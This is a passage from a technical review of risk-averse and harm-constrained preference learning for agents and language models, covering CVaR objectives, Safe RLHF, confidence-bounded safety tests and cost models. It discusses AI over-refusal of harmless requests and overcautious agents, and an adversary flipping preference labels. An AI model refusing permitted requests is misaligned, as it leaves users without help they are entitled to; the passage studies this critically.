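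Static CVaR has a different drawback. An agent that recalculates it during an episode can depart from its original plan. Suppose the agent maximises its average return over the worst 10% of episodes, and a gust has a 10% chance of blowing it onto a ledge. If the episodes on the ledge are the worst 10%, the original plan maximises the average return from there. An agent that applies the 10% level again on the ledge considers only the worst 1% of the original episodes and may choose differently. Keeping the original target and subtracting each reward as it arrives prevents this.

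Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues prove that, when labelers judge only whole episodes, their algorithm's average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero for both static and nested CVaR. The agent has to remember everything that has happened so far, because it isn't told the reward for each step. The bound for nested CVaR, unlike the one for static CVaR, has a term that grows when some situations are hard to reach. If the chance of reaching the rarest one falls from 1% to 0.01%, that term grows tenfold. Both guarantees assume that the reward is linear in known features.

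### From few comparisons to a cautious policy

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses static CVaR to avoid behaviours that labelers have rarely compared. Its method, UA-PbRL, learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and cannot collect more labels.

This relies on an imbalance in the data. Suppose developers record as many runs on a steady route as on a windy one, then draw pairs at random. The steady runs are nearly identical, so all their comparisons train the reward model on the same behaviour, whereas the windy runs all differ, so each kind appears in few comparisons. In one test, most distinct clips appeared in 3 to 11 comparisons, but one appeared in 1,277.

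The first step is to estimate how likely each run is to beat an average run. UA-PbRL describes its doubt about this probability $\phi$ with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. In the simplest version, both start at 1, each win adds 1 to the first, and each loss adds 1 to the second. The run's reward is $\ln(\phi/(1-\phi))$, which is zero for an average run. This table gives the average of that reward under the Beta distribution, and the average over its worst tenth:

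| Record | Beta distribution | Average reward | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wins, 2 losses | Beta(4, 3) | 0.33 | −1.1 |
| 60 wins, 40 losses | Beta(61, 41) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 50 wins, 50 losses | Beta(51, 51) | 0 | −0.35 |
| 3 wins, no losses | Beta(4, 1) | 1.83 | −0.2 |

The first two runs each won 60% of their comparisons. But a policy that ranks runs by the worst tenth places the first below a run that won only half of its hundred comparisons.

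In larger tasks exact repeats are rare, so a neural network estimates the two parameters, $\alpha_\tau$ and $\beta_\tau$, from the run $\tau$ itself. The method then repeatedly updates the run's strength $s = e^r$:

$$s \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\dfrac{\alpha_\tau}{s+1} + \sum_j w_j\,\dfrac{s_j}{s+s_j}}{\dfrac{\beta_\tau}{s+1} + \sum_j \dfrac{l_j}{s+s_j}}$$

where $w_j$ and $l_j$ count the run's wins and losses against run $j$. The Beta parameters act as extra wins and losses against an average run. A reward model learns to reproduce the updated rewards, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every step.

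The spread the method learns is only a rough measure of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues prove that the updates converge to the same reward from any starting value, so different starting values give different answers only because the method stops early. They argue that larger Beta parameters leave less spread, which is plausible, but the spread also depends on the number of updates. The method also uses the comparisons twice, once in the Beta parameters and once in the update.

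The next component is the *critic*, the part of the agent that predicts future return. It predicts 32 quantiles, which together describe the whole distribution of returns, whereas an ordinary critic predicts only the mean. It learns from rewards drawn at random from the reward model, so a wide reward distribution produces a wide distribution of returns. The critic also lowers its predictions for actions missing from the recorded runs. Finally, the policy learns to maximise the static CVaR at 10%, using the running target described above.

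UA-PbRL thus applies a method designed for outcome risk to uncertainty about the reward. Its critic cannot distinguish a route that sometimes ends badly from one that labelers have rarely compared.

### The price in mazes and robot tasks

The researchers first tried the method on a small grid where one route was short but crossed squares in which 10% of moves were random. They set the labels so that a run on this risky route was preferred to a run on the long, safe one with probability 0.6. The reward model learned a mean reward of about 0 for each risky square and −0.05 for each safe one, but the standard deviations were about 0.08 and 0.002, respectively. The agent took the safe route, even though most labels favoured the risky one.

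When Xu and colleagues raised the probability to 0.7 and 0.8, the gap between the means grew while the difference in spread stayed about the same. A strong enough preference should therefore outweigh the caution, but their plots for these cases show rewards, not the routes agents took.

Larger tests used three mazes, a four-legged robot (Ant) and a swimming robot (Swimmer). Each had a region where random noise disturbed the agent's movements. The table compares UA-PbRL with whichever other method had the highest mean return. The ± figures are standard deviations across 100 episodes and four training runs.

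| Task | Agent | Mean return | Worst-10% average | Steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | Best rival | 47.6 ± 16.4 | −30.3 ± 44.6 | 310.5 ± 32.4 |
| | UA-PbRL | 32.6 ± 33.5 | −16.6 ± 58.9 | 86.1 ± 86.4 |
| Maze 2 | Best rival | 65.8 ± 5.2 | 48.3 ± 8.0 | 98.0 ± 16.1 |
| | UA-PbRL | 65.4 ± 11.2 | 53.1 ± 10.5 | 5.2 ± 7.3 |
| Maze 3 | Best rival | 68.6 ± 7.5 | 41.8 ± 16.7 | 107.1 ± 71.2 |
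| | UA-PbRL | 70.3 ± 15.4 | 48.9 ± 55.1 | 27.7 ± 33.1 |
| Ant | Best rival | −1,583 ± 75 | −2,922 ± 99 | 68.5 ± 6.5 |
| | UA-PbRL | −1,896 ± 70 | −2,215 ± 99 | 21.8 ± 3.9 |
| Swimmer | Best rival | −2,498 ± 307 | −3,981 ± 302 | 293.8 ± 39.6 |
| | UA-PbRL | −2,913 ± 184 | −3,498 ± 231 | 113.6 ± 11.5 |

In the Ant robot task, UA-PbRL lost 313 points of mean return and gained 707 in the worst tenth of episodes. In the Swimmer robot task, it lost 415 points of mean return and gained 483 in the worst tenth, leaving it with the lowest mean and the best worst-case result of all the methods. On a weighted average of the two figures, UA-PbRL scores higher in Ant if the worst tenth gets more than 31% of the weight, and in Swimmer if it gets more than 46%.

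The maze results are harder to interpret. UA-PbRL's average score dropped very little in maze 2 and was slightly ahead in maze 3, so avoiding the risky region doesn't have to lower the score. But its worst-case averages in mazes 1 and 3 vary by more than 50 points either way, far more than its lead over the other methods. The drop in risky steps in maze 2 is much more convincing evidence.

In Ant, the researchers also varied the share of outcomes that the policy protects:

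| CVaR level | Mean return | Worst-10% average | Steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2,084 | −2,420 | 19.1 |
| 10% | −1,896 | −2,215 | 21.8 |
| 20% | −1,993 | −2,539 | 30.1 |
| 100% (the mean) | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53.2 |

Moving from the mean to the 10% level lowered the mean return by 128 points and improved the worst tenth by 420. The 5% level made both worse and hardly reduced the risky steps, possibly because the worst 5% covers fewer than two of the critic's 32 quantiles, so the policy trains on a poor estimate.

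The Beta parameters mattered too. When Xu and colleagues replaced them with the same uninformative values for every run, the mean fell to −2,061 and the worst-10% average to −2,577.

### Rare and dangerous, or only rare

In these experiments, the dangerous runs are by design also rare in the data. The noise that makes the region risky also makes the runs through it more varied, so each kind of run appears in few comparisons. UA-PbRL then avoids the region because it has few labels for each kind of run.

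The preference labels also came from rules. In the mazes, runs by the risky policy were preferred 60% of the time by design. In Ant and Swimmer, the clip with the higher reward was preferred if the difference exceeded 10 points, and otherwise the clip with more risky steps was preferred. This rule does not represent how people weigh danger.

The method would probably avoid a route that is safe and good but rarely recorded, and none of the mazes or robot tasks includes one. Suppose a few recorded runs on the headland used a sheltered footpath that earns more than the long route and never leads to a fall. If the footpath won all three of its comparisons, its record would match the last row of the earlier table. Its average reward is by far the highest, but the average of its worst tenth is below that of a route with 60 wins and 40 losses. The agent would then avoid the footpath, giving up reward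 without gaining any safety.

Counting comparisons can also fail in the other direction. If most of the recorded runs follow the cliff edge, labelers compare that route hundreds of times and its reward distribution becomes narrow. The agent would then be cautious only if the recordings contained enough falls.

### Human labels and evasive answers

Xu and colleagues also used real human preferences for two simulated robots, a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah". They added random penalties to the original tasks. The cheetah had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step above a speed limit, and the walker had the same chance of losing 30 when it leaned too far. The recordings came either from a partly trained agent's practice or from a mixture of expert and weaker runs.

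| Task and recordings | Mean, ordinary preference training | Mean, UA-PbRL | Worst 10%, ordinary | Worst 10%, UA-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, practice | 449 | 679 | 223 | 659 |
| Walker, expert mixture | 426 | 1,153 | 270 | 932 |
| Cheetah, practice | 31 | 384 | −438 | 177 |
| Cheetah, expert mixture | 553 | 551 | 134 | 184 |

Caution raised the mean in three cases and lowered it by only 2 points in the fourth. This is good evidence that the method works with human labels, but little evidence of how much average reward caution sacrifices. A 10% chance of losing 70 points is an average loss of 7 points per step, so speeding probably lowered the mean as well as the worst results. The people had labelled recordings of the original tasks, which had no such penalties, so their labels could not reflect the danger. High speeds and steep angles were also rare in the recordings, so rarity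 was again a useful warning.

Xu and colleagues trained two language models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), on 10,000 comparisons that put safety first. GPT-4o then judged the answers to 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm. Llama 3 trained with UA-PbRL beat the untrained Llama 65.7% of the time, compared with 59.3% for ordinary preference training, a difference of about 18 prompts. With TinyLlama, the figures were 61.1% and 53.2%. An existing method that models disagreement between labelers' objectives came close to UA-PbRL, at 62.9% with Llama 3 and 60.7% with TinyLlama.

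In a published example, a user asks how to forge passports. The ordinary model lists some methods, while the UA-PbRL model refuses but suggests asking on Quora or Reddit. Xu and colleagues present the win rates as evidence about evasive answers, but a win rate for harmlessness does not measure how often a model evades a question. Every test prompt also came from a harm category, so the test could not show whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests, where caution would make it less useful.

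The researchers selected the training data to contain more safe answers than harmful ones. If refusals were rare in the dataset, the same method would presumably give them lower scores.

### Risk-aware direct preference optimisation

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, bring nested risk measures to DPO. Each word fragment, or token, of an answer counts as one step. The training loss includes a term that measures how far the trained model $\pi_\theta$ has moved from the reference model:

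$$D(x,y) = \sum_{t} \Phi_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x, y^{<t})}{\pi_\theta(z \mid x, y^{<t})}\right)$$

Here $y^{<t}$ is the answer so far and $z$ is a possible next token. If $\Phi$ is the mean, the sum is over ordinary token-level KL divergences. The risk-aware version replaces the mean with CVaR or a similar measure.

The method defines risk as drift from the reference model, and its loss has no term for harm. If the reference model often gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, the method treats a new, safer answer as riskier than repeating that dose. It may therefore preserve the reference model's abilities, but it protects people from bad outcomes only as far as the reference model or the labels already do.

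In tests on film reviews and assistant dialogues, the method usually matched or beat competing methods at predicting which answer people preferred, with less drift. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it won 55.7% of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 44.7% for DPO and 52.2% for a token-level method without the risk measure. The results table lists a GPT-4 model as the opponent, but it would be surprising for models of at most 2.8 billion parameters to win that often, so the differences between methods are more informative than the percentages.

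### False labels about the worst tenth

CVaR also makes a policy more sensitive to errors in the agent's estimates. At the 10% level, outcomes in the worst tenth get up to ten times their normal weight, which magnifies errors in both their values and their probabilities. If the agent's estimate of the chance of a fall is off by one percentage point, the short route's mean is off by 1 point, but its CVaR at 20% is off by 5.

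Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that keeps collecting labels while an adversary reverses some of them. After each of $K$ episodes, a labeler compares the agent's run with a fixed reference run, and the adversary can flip at most $C$ labels in total. If the agent knows how its actions affect the environment, its total loss of CVaR compared with the best policy is at most of order

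$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha}$$

apart from smaller terms and logarithms, where $d$ is the number of reward features and $\kappa$ measures how strongly labels respond to differences in reward. Moving from the mean to the worst tenth multiplies the first term by about 3.2, but the second, which comes from the false labels, by 10.

To limit the damage, the method gives less weight to comparisons whose features are poorly covered by earlier ones, since a single false label on one of these could change the estimate a lot. Ni and Lai tested this on a two-step simulated problem with 6,000 episodes, 20 flipped labels and a CVaR level of 20%. The total loss was between 2,603 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for the same method without the weights. A version that treated every label as correct sometimes had a lower loss, but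 with 80 flipped labels, the true reward fell outside its range of plausible rewards in all ten runs.

This agent is cautious about random outcomes but optimistic about rewards it is unsure of. It picks the most favourable reward function that fits the labels so far and follows the policy with the best CVaR under it. On the headland, it would try the rarely labelled footpath that UA-PbRL avoids, and new labels would soon show that the path is good. It would try a rarely labelled cliff path just as readily, which is harmless in a simulator but could break a real robot.

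## Separate limits on harm

A cautious reward model or a CVaR objective combines benefit and harm in a single number. Developers can also measure harm separately and train the agent to maximize reward while keeping average harm below a limit.

### A limit sets a price

The standard framework for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task, consists of situations, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit $d$ on the expected total cost. If $J_R(\pi)$ is a policy's expected return and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the problem is

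$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

On the headland, suppose each fall has a cost of 1, so that the expected cost is the probability of a fall, and the limit is 4%. An agent that takes the short route with probability $p$ falls with probability $0.1p$ and averages $80 + 10p$ points. Under the limit, it can take the short route at most 40% of the time, which earns 84 points on average. The reward gap is then 6 points, compared with 10 for an agent that never takes the short route.

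The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a charge. The *Lagrangian* subtracts $\lambda$ points for each unit of cost above the limit:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The agent maximises $L$, while the training algorithm looks for the *multiplier* $\lambda$ that makes this maximum as small as possible. For the two routes,

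$$L = 80 + 10p - \lambda(0.1p - 0.04) = 80 + 0.04\lambda + p\,(10 - 0.1\lambda)$$

If $\lambda$ is below 100, the agent always takes the short route and $L$ is $90 - 0.06\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 100, the agent always goes inland and $L$ is $80 + 0.04\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda = 100$, where $L$ is 84, the same as the average for the 40% mixture.

Raising the limit from 4% to 5% would let the agent take the short route half the time and earn 85 points on average, one more point for one more percentage point of falls. The multiplier is therefore 100 points per unit of fall probability. Avoiding the cliff also breaks even when a fall does 100 points of harm that the reward leaves out, because both numbers measure how much reward the agent gives up per fall avoided.

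A developer who chooses a limit therefore also decides how heavily harm counts against reward, perhaps without noticing. If the short route led to a fall only 1% of the time, a limit of 0.4% would again allow that route on 40% of crossings, but the multiplier would be 1,900. The limit can also be wrong. The agent should never take the short route if a fall does more damage than the break-even amount, and should always take it if a fall does less, so a 4% limit gives the best policy only if a fall does exactly 100 points of damage.

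With more than two options, the reward gained by loosening a limit on harm usually depends on where the limit is set. In the Craftax survival game, allowing one kill per episode raised the score by about 3 points, and allowing more kills did not raise it further.

### How training finds the price

Nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it during training. After measuring the policy's average cost $\hat J_C$, it applies the update

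$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big\}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it.

Suppose $\eta$ is 400, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and the agent finds its best response after every update. At first it takes the short route, falls 10% of the time and exceeds the limit by 0.06, which raises $\lambda$ by 24. After five updates $\lambda$ is 120, and the process enters a cycle:

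| Multiplier | Route taken | Probability of a fall | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | long | 0 | −16 |
| 104 | long | 0 | −16 |
| 88 | short | 10% | +24 |
| 112 | long | 0 | −16 |
| 96 | short | 10% | +24 |

The agent takes the short route in two rounds out of five, so over the cycle it falls on an average of 4% of crossings and scores an average of 84 points. But no single policy in the table achieves both figures. If the developer stops training at the policy in the third row, the finished agent falls on 10% of its crossings.

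A KL penalty makes the agent's choice of route change gradually with the multiplier. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that picks each route half the time, a multiplier of 104 makes the agent take the short route 40% of the time. Without the penalty, no fixed multiplier would reliably produce this mixture, because the agent would always take the short route below 100 and the other route above it.

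### Safe RLHF and a margin for error

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this framework to language models trained on human preferences. Labelers ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Labelers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

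The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a *cost model* $C$, which predicts harm. Rankings alone would leave the zero point of the cost scale arbitrary, and a limit would then have no meaning. The safe and unsafe marks fix this. For a more harmful answer $y_w$ and a less harmful answer $y_l$, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

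where $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, as if labelers had compared each answer with an imaginary borderline case.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a harm score below zero. Because that is hard to enforce, they limited the average score instead, with an adjustable margin. Three rounds of labelling and training reduced the share of harmful answers from 53.08% to 2.45% on their evaluation prompts. The model's helpfulness rating from human judges also rose by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original model.

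The original model, Alpaca-7B, was weak, so the gain doesn't measure how much helpfulness the limit sacrificed. A fairer comparison tested the adjustable multiplier against seven fixed penalty weights for harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even moderate weights did worse than the multiplier. The multiplier can fall once most answers are safe, which lets the model become more helpful.

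The measured average cost may be below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets aside some prompts for a final safety test and releases the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost meets the limit:

$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le d$$

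Here $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs of $m$ test answers, and $t$ depends on the confidence required. If the model fails the test, the method returns no solution, and the developer can keep the base model. Training uses a wider margin than the test so that the finished model is likely to pass.

On the headland, with a 4% limit and 90% confidence, the agent would pass with at most 32 falls in 1,000 test crossings. An agent whose true fall rate is 3.2% would average 83.2 points but fail the test about half the time, so an agent needs a lower true rate to pass reliably. With only 100 test crossings, it could fall at most twice and still pass. More test crossings would therefore reduce the reward gap.

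In practice, HC-RLHF did not lose helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF. GPT-4 compared their answers to 100 new prompts, using versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters:

| Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

A stricter limit cannot explain the gain in helpfulness, because ruling out more policies cannot raise the best achievable reward. Safe RLHF probably ended training further from the best policy its limit allowed, just as a clumsy agent on the headland can score less than a cautious one.

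If the developer asks for 90% confidence, HC-RLHF guarantees that the chance of releasing a model above the limit is at most 10%. None of 30 small trials released an unsafe model. In one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. However, the guarantee covers only the average score from the learned cost model, on prompts like those in the test. If the cost model scores a dangerous answer as safe, the test counts it as safe. The guarantee also relies on the average score being roughly normally distributed.

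### Limits without a cost model

Small errors in predicted reward and cost can add up over a long robot task. PreSa, the method Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) present in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, does not learn a model of either. It trains the policy directly on recorded stretches of behaviour, using labels that show which of two stretches does the task better and whether each one is safe.

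As in DPO, the policy's own probabilities supply a score. For a stretch $\tau$, it is

$$\psi(\tau) = \beta \sum_t \gamma^t \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

which is high if the trained policy is much more likely than the reference policy to act that way. PreSa turns this score into a predicted safety label, and the predicted probability of the correct label is $\sigma(y(\psi(\tau) - z))$. Here $y$ is +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe, and $z$ is the average score. Training fits the preferences while requiring the average probability of a correct label to be at least $\delta$. A multiplier again balances the two aims.

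Gong and colleagues generated 10,000 labelled pairs from known rewards and costs in simulated robot and driving tasks. They compared PreSa with an adapted version of Safe RLHF. Costs below 1 meet the limit:

| Tasks | Safe RLHF reward | Safe RLHF cost | PreSa reward | PreSa cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym, 10 tasks | 0.24 | 1.50 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| BulletGym, 4 tasks | 0.53 | 1.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
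| MetaDrive, 3 tasks | 0.39 | 1.28 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

PreSa met the limit on 14 of the 17 tasks, compared with 4 for Safe RLHF. It earned 92% of Safe RLHF's reward in SafetyGym, but only 53% in BulletGym and 69% in MetaDrive. Safe RLHF earned some of its extra reward by breaking the limit, so not all of the difference counts against PreSa. But PreSa stayed below a third of the limit in BulletGym, which suggests that it was more cautious there than necessary.

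The setting $\delta$ is a poor substitute for a direct limit on harm. With $\delta$ at 0.65, the cost was 0.43 on a task with a rolling ball and 1.83 on one with a circling drone. Raising $\delta$ to 0.95 reduced the drone's cost to 0.72 and lowered its reward from 0.59 to 0.54, which is a reasonable exchange. On the ball task, the same change lowered the reward from 0.22 to 0.19, although the agent had already met the limit at 0.65.

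In a test with real human labels for two driving tasks, human judges rated 85% of PreSa's behaviour as safe, compared with 77% for an agent trained on overall preferences and 63% for Safe RLHF. PreSa also completed the tasks better than either. The test used few runs, but its results support collecting separate labels for success and safety.

Developers may also want to add a limit to an agent that already performs well. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy trained for reward and fine-tunes it on 100 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones. At every recorded step, the current policy generates an alternative action. Training favours the recorded action if the run was safe and the alternative if it was unsafe. An extra term in the training objective makes the policy imitate the safe runs, which also earned high rewards. Without this term, the agent became much too cautious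 and its return collapsed.

*PREFINE* describes the original reward behaviour as maintained, but its results show a substantial loss. Averaged over the individual tasks, they are:

| Tasks | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, 7 tasks | 0.83 | 0.66 | 6.71 | 0.22 |
| Bullet Gym, 5 tasks | 0.93 | 0.63 | 4.17 | 0.56 |

Reward fell on 11 of the 12 tasks. Agents kept 79% of their reward in Safety Gym and 68% in Bullet Gym, while cost fell by 97% and 87% respectively. The trade-off varied greatly between tasks. A four-legged robot cut its cost from 8.04 to 0.13 with no loss of reward, whereas an agent in the rolling-ball task lost more than half its reward. Most agents' costs also ended far below the limit of 1, so some agents could probably have kept more reward while staying within the limit.

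### Cost models that miss large harms

Comparisons can show that one accident is worse than another without showing how much worse. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) explain why this matters for limits in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. In many tasks, one mistake leads to others, so a few runs have very large costs. For example, a robot that hits an obstacle is likely to hit more. A cost model based on the Bradley-Terry formula tends to learn a more symmetric distribution and underestimates the average cost, so the agent appears to meet the limit when it does not.

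PbCRL changes how the cost model learns from safety labels. An unsafe run has to score above a positive threshold, not just above zero, which stretches the upper end of the cost distribution. During training, people label a few new runs, and the method adjusts the threshold until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share.

The next table gives results for three robot navigation tasks. The first column of results is for an agent that knows the true costs. RLSF is an earlier method that learns from labels marking each step as safe or unsafe.

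| Task and cost limit | | Known costs | Standard cost model | PbCRL | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | Return | 23.50 | 24.26 | 23.41 | 5.78 |
| | Cost | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 8.20 |
| Push, 35 | Return | 4.77 | 4.09 | 3.20 | 1.07 |
| | Cost | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 20.05 |
| Button, 40 | Return | 8.96 | 9.01 | 8.73 | −2.01 |
| | Cost | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 4.26 |

Agents trained with the standard cost model exceeded the harm limit on all three tasks, and on five of six when the walking and running tasks are included. RLSF was too cautious. On the button task it used about a tenth of the permitted cost and ended with a negative return, probably because its cost model overestimated danger. PbCRL stayed under every limit and earned 67% to almost 100% of the return of the agent that knew the true costs.

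On the button task, the standard cost model earned the highest return, slightly more than the agent with perfect information, but only by exceeding the limit by a quarter.

PbCRL assumes that labels contain no errors, and its initial threshold has to suit the task, because one that is too high makes the agent overcautious. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) uses messier data, from people with different goals but similar ideas about safety. Its method extracts safe skills from the combined preferences and teaches an agent to use them in new tasks. The method substantially lowered safety costs, with task performance comparable to that of agents trained on the true safety signal.

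### Average limits and rare disasters

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on average cost treats a 4% chance of a loss of 100 the same as a 0.04% chance of a loss of 10,000. Many people would accept the first risk in return for some benefit but not the second, particularly if the larger loss is irreversible.

The problem is worse if safe answers can have negative costs, as they do in Safe RLHF. Nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 18 average zero, so the harmless answers cancel out the harmful one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". One remedy is to count every negative cost as zero, so that harmless answers can't cancel out harmful ones.

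A more general reply is to limit the whole distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the trained model with a reference model at every quantile. If $Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of answers do not exceed, their method, RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big\{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\, 0\big\}\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The weights $w$ determine which answers matter most. Equal weights cover the whole range, while CVaR weights count only the most harmful share.

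The formula adds up improvements but leaves out the parts of the distribution where the model gets worse. Suppose three quarters of the distribution improve by 20 units and the most harmful quarter gets worse by 20. With equal weights, the total is 15, so the model passes the threshold of 10 used in the experiments. If all the weight were on the most harmful quarter, the total would be 0 and the model would fail. The choice of weights therefore matters a great deal if the aim is to prevent disasters.

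Chittepu and colleagues tested seven sets of weights on a 3-billion-parameter language model, using BeaverTails (2023), a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The learned cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 97% for the CVaR version of RAD. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, as expected from a method that concentrates on the worst answers. It also lost more often on learned reward, so the extra safety came with reduced helpfulness.

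Four other versions scored between 94% and 96%, and three of those roughly matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness. But the version with equal weights scored 92% and one that focused on a single quantile scored 88%, and both varied widely between training runs. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. That advantage was smaller than the variation between runs.

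None of these methods can control a harm that never appears in the data. A 4,000-answer safety test, the size HC-RLHF used in one experiment, has only a 4% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers. To prevent such failures, developers need to search for them deliberately or set rules that forbid particular actions.

### Refusals and safe partial answers

A chatbot can meet almost any harm limit by refusing to answer. *Over-refusal*, or declining harmless requests, is the chatbot's equivalent of taking the long route.

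Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests. It can tell how risky each one looks, but not what the user intends.

| Requests | Chance that a full answer does harm | Expected harmful answers | Expected harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 899.1 |
| 80 | 5% | 4 | 76 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |

If the chatbot answers everything, about 15 answers do harm. Refusing the riskiest 20 requests prevents 10 of these and brings the rate of harmful answers under 0.5%, but it also turns away 10 harmless users. To get the rate below 0.1%, the chatbot also has to refuse nearly all of the next 80 requests, which prevents about 4 more harmful answers but turns away about 76 more harmless users. Lowering the limit from 0.5% to 0.1% therefore raises the number of harmless users turned away for each harmful answer prevented from 1 to about 19.

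A test that used only dangerous prompts would show only the benefit of a stricter limit on harm. The evaluation of Safe RLHF used prompts written for 14 categories of harm, prompts from existing datasets, and deliberate attacks on the model, so its helpfulness ratings do not directly measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. Developers need to report harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests together.

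Separate limits on harm can also give the model options besides complying or refusing. Earlier training had taught models to do one or the other, depending mainly on whether the request looked harmful. OpenAI introduced *safe-completion* training with GPT-5 in August 2025. It penalises unsafe content in the answer according to its severity and otherwise rewards helpfulness, which can include explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. If a question has both innocent and dangerous uses, the model might give general information without the details that would enable harm.

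In the example, suppose a partial answer to any of the 80 ambiguous requests is worth 70% as much as a full one to harmless users and is useless for doing harm. The chatbot would then lose the equivalent of about 23 full answers instead of 76, with the same reduction in harm. A better alternative reduces the reward lost by avoiding risk, as a sheltered footpath would on the headland. But partial answers can still contain dangerous details, so the cost model has to score them as accurately as full ones.

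The right limit also depends on who uses the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against harm while the model writes an answer, without changing the model. In principle, a developer could use the same model with a strict limit for a children's service and a looser one for a hospital pharmacy.

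## How much caution to set, and when it backfires

Each of these methods has a setting that determines how cautious the agent is, and the developer has to choose it.

| Method | Setting | Effect of raising it | What a good choice requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty | λ, the charge per unit of variance | Lowers the score of behaviours on which reward models disagree | Uncertainty estimates that match the real errors |
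| KL penalty | β, the strength of the penalty | Keeps the policy closer to the reference policy | An acceptable reference policy, and true outcomes measured at several strengths |
| CVaR | α, the share of outcomes that counts | Makes the agent *less* cautious | Enough bad outcomes in the data to estimate their average |
| Cost limit | d, the permitted average harm | Makes the agent *less* cautious | A reliable measure of harm, and a view on how much reward to give up for avoiding it |

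These settings can also interact. In the formula that Hahami and colleagues derived, λ is 1/(2β). If a developer uses the same β for both penalties, doubling it keeps the policy closer to the reference but halves the penalty for uncertainty.

People usually know what result they want, such as falls on at most 4% of crossings. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many algorithms instead require a penalty weight or a limit on how far the policy may move, whose value the developer has to find by trial and error. A bad choice can lower the return without making the agent safer.

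### Doubt in the wrong places

A penalty for uncertainty helps only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the reward model is wrong. A variance penalty also magnifies errors in the estimate. If the estimated standard deviation is twice the real one, the penalty is four times as large as it should be.

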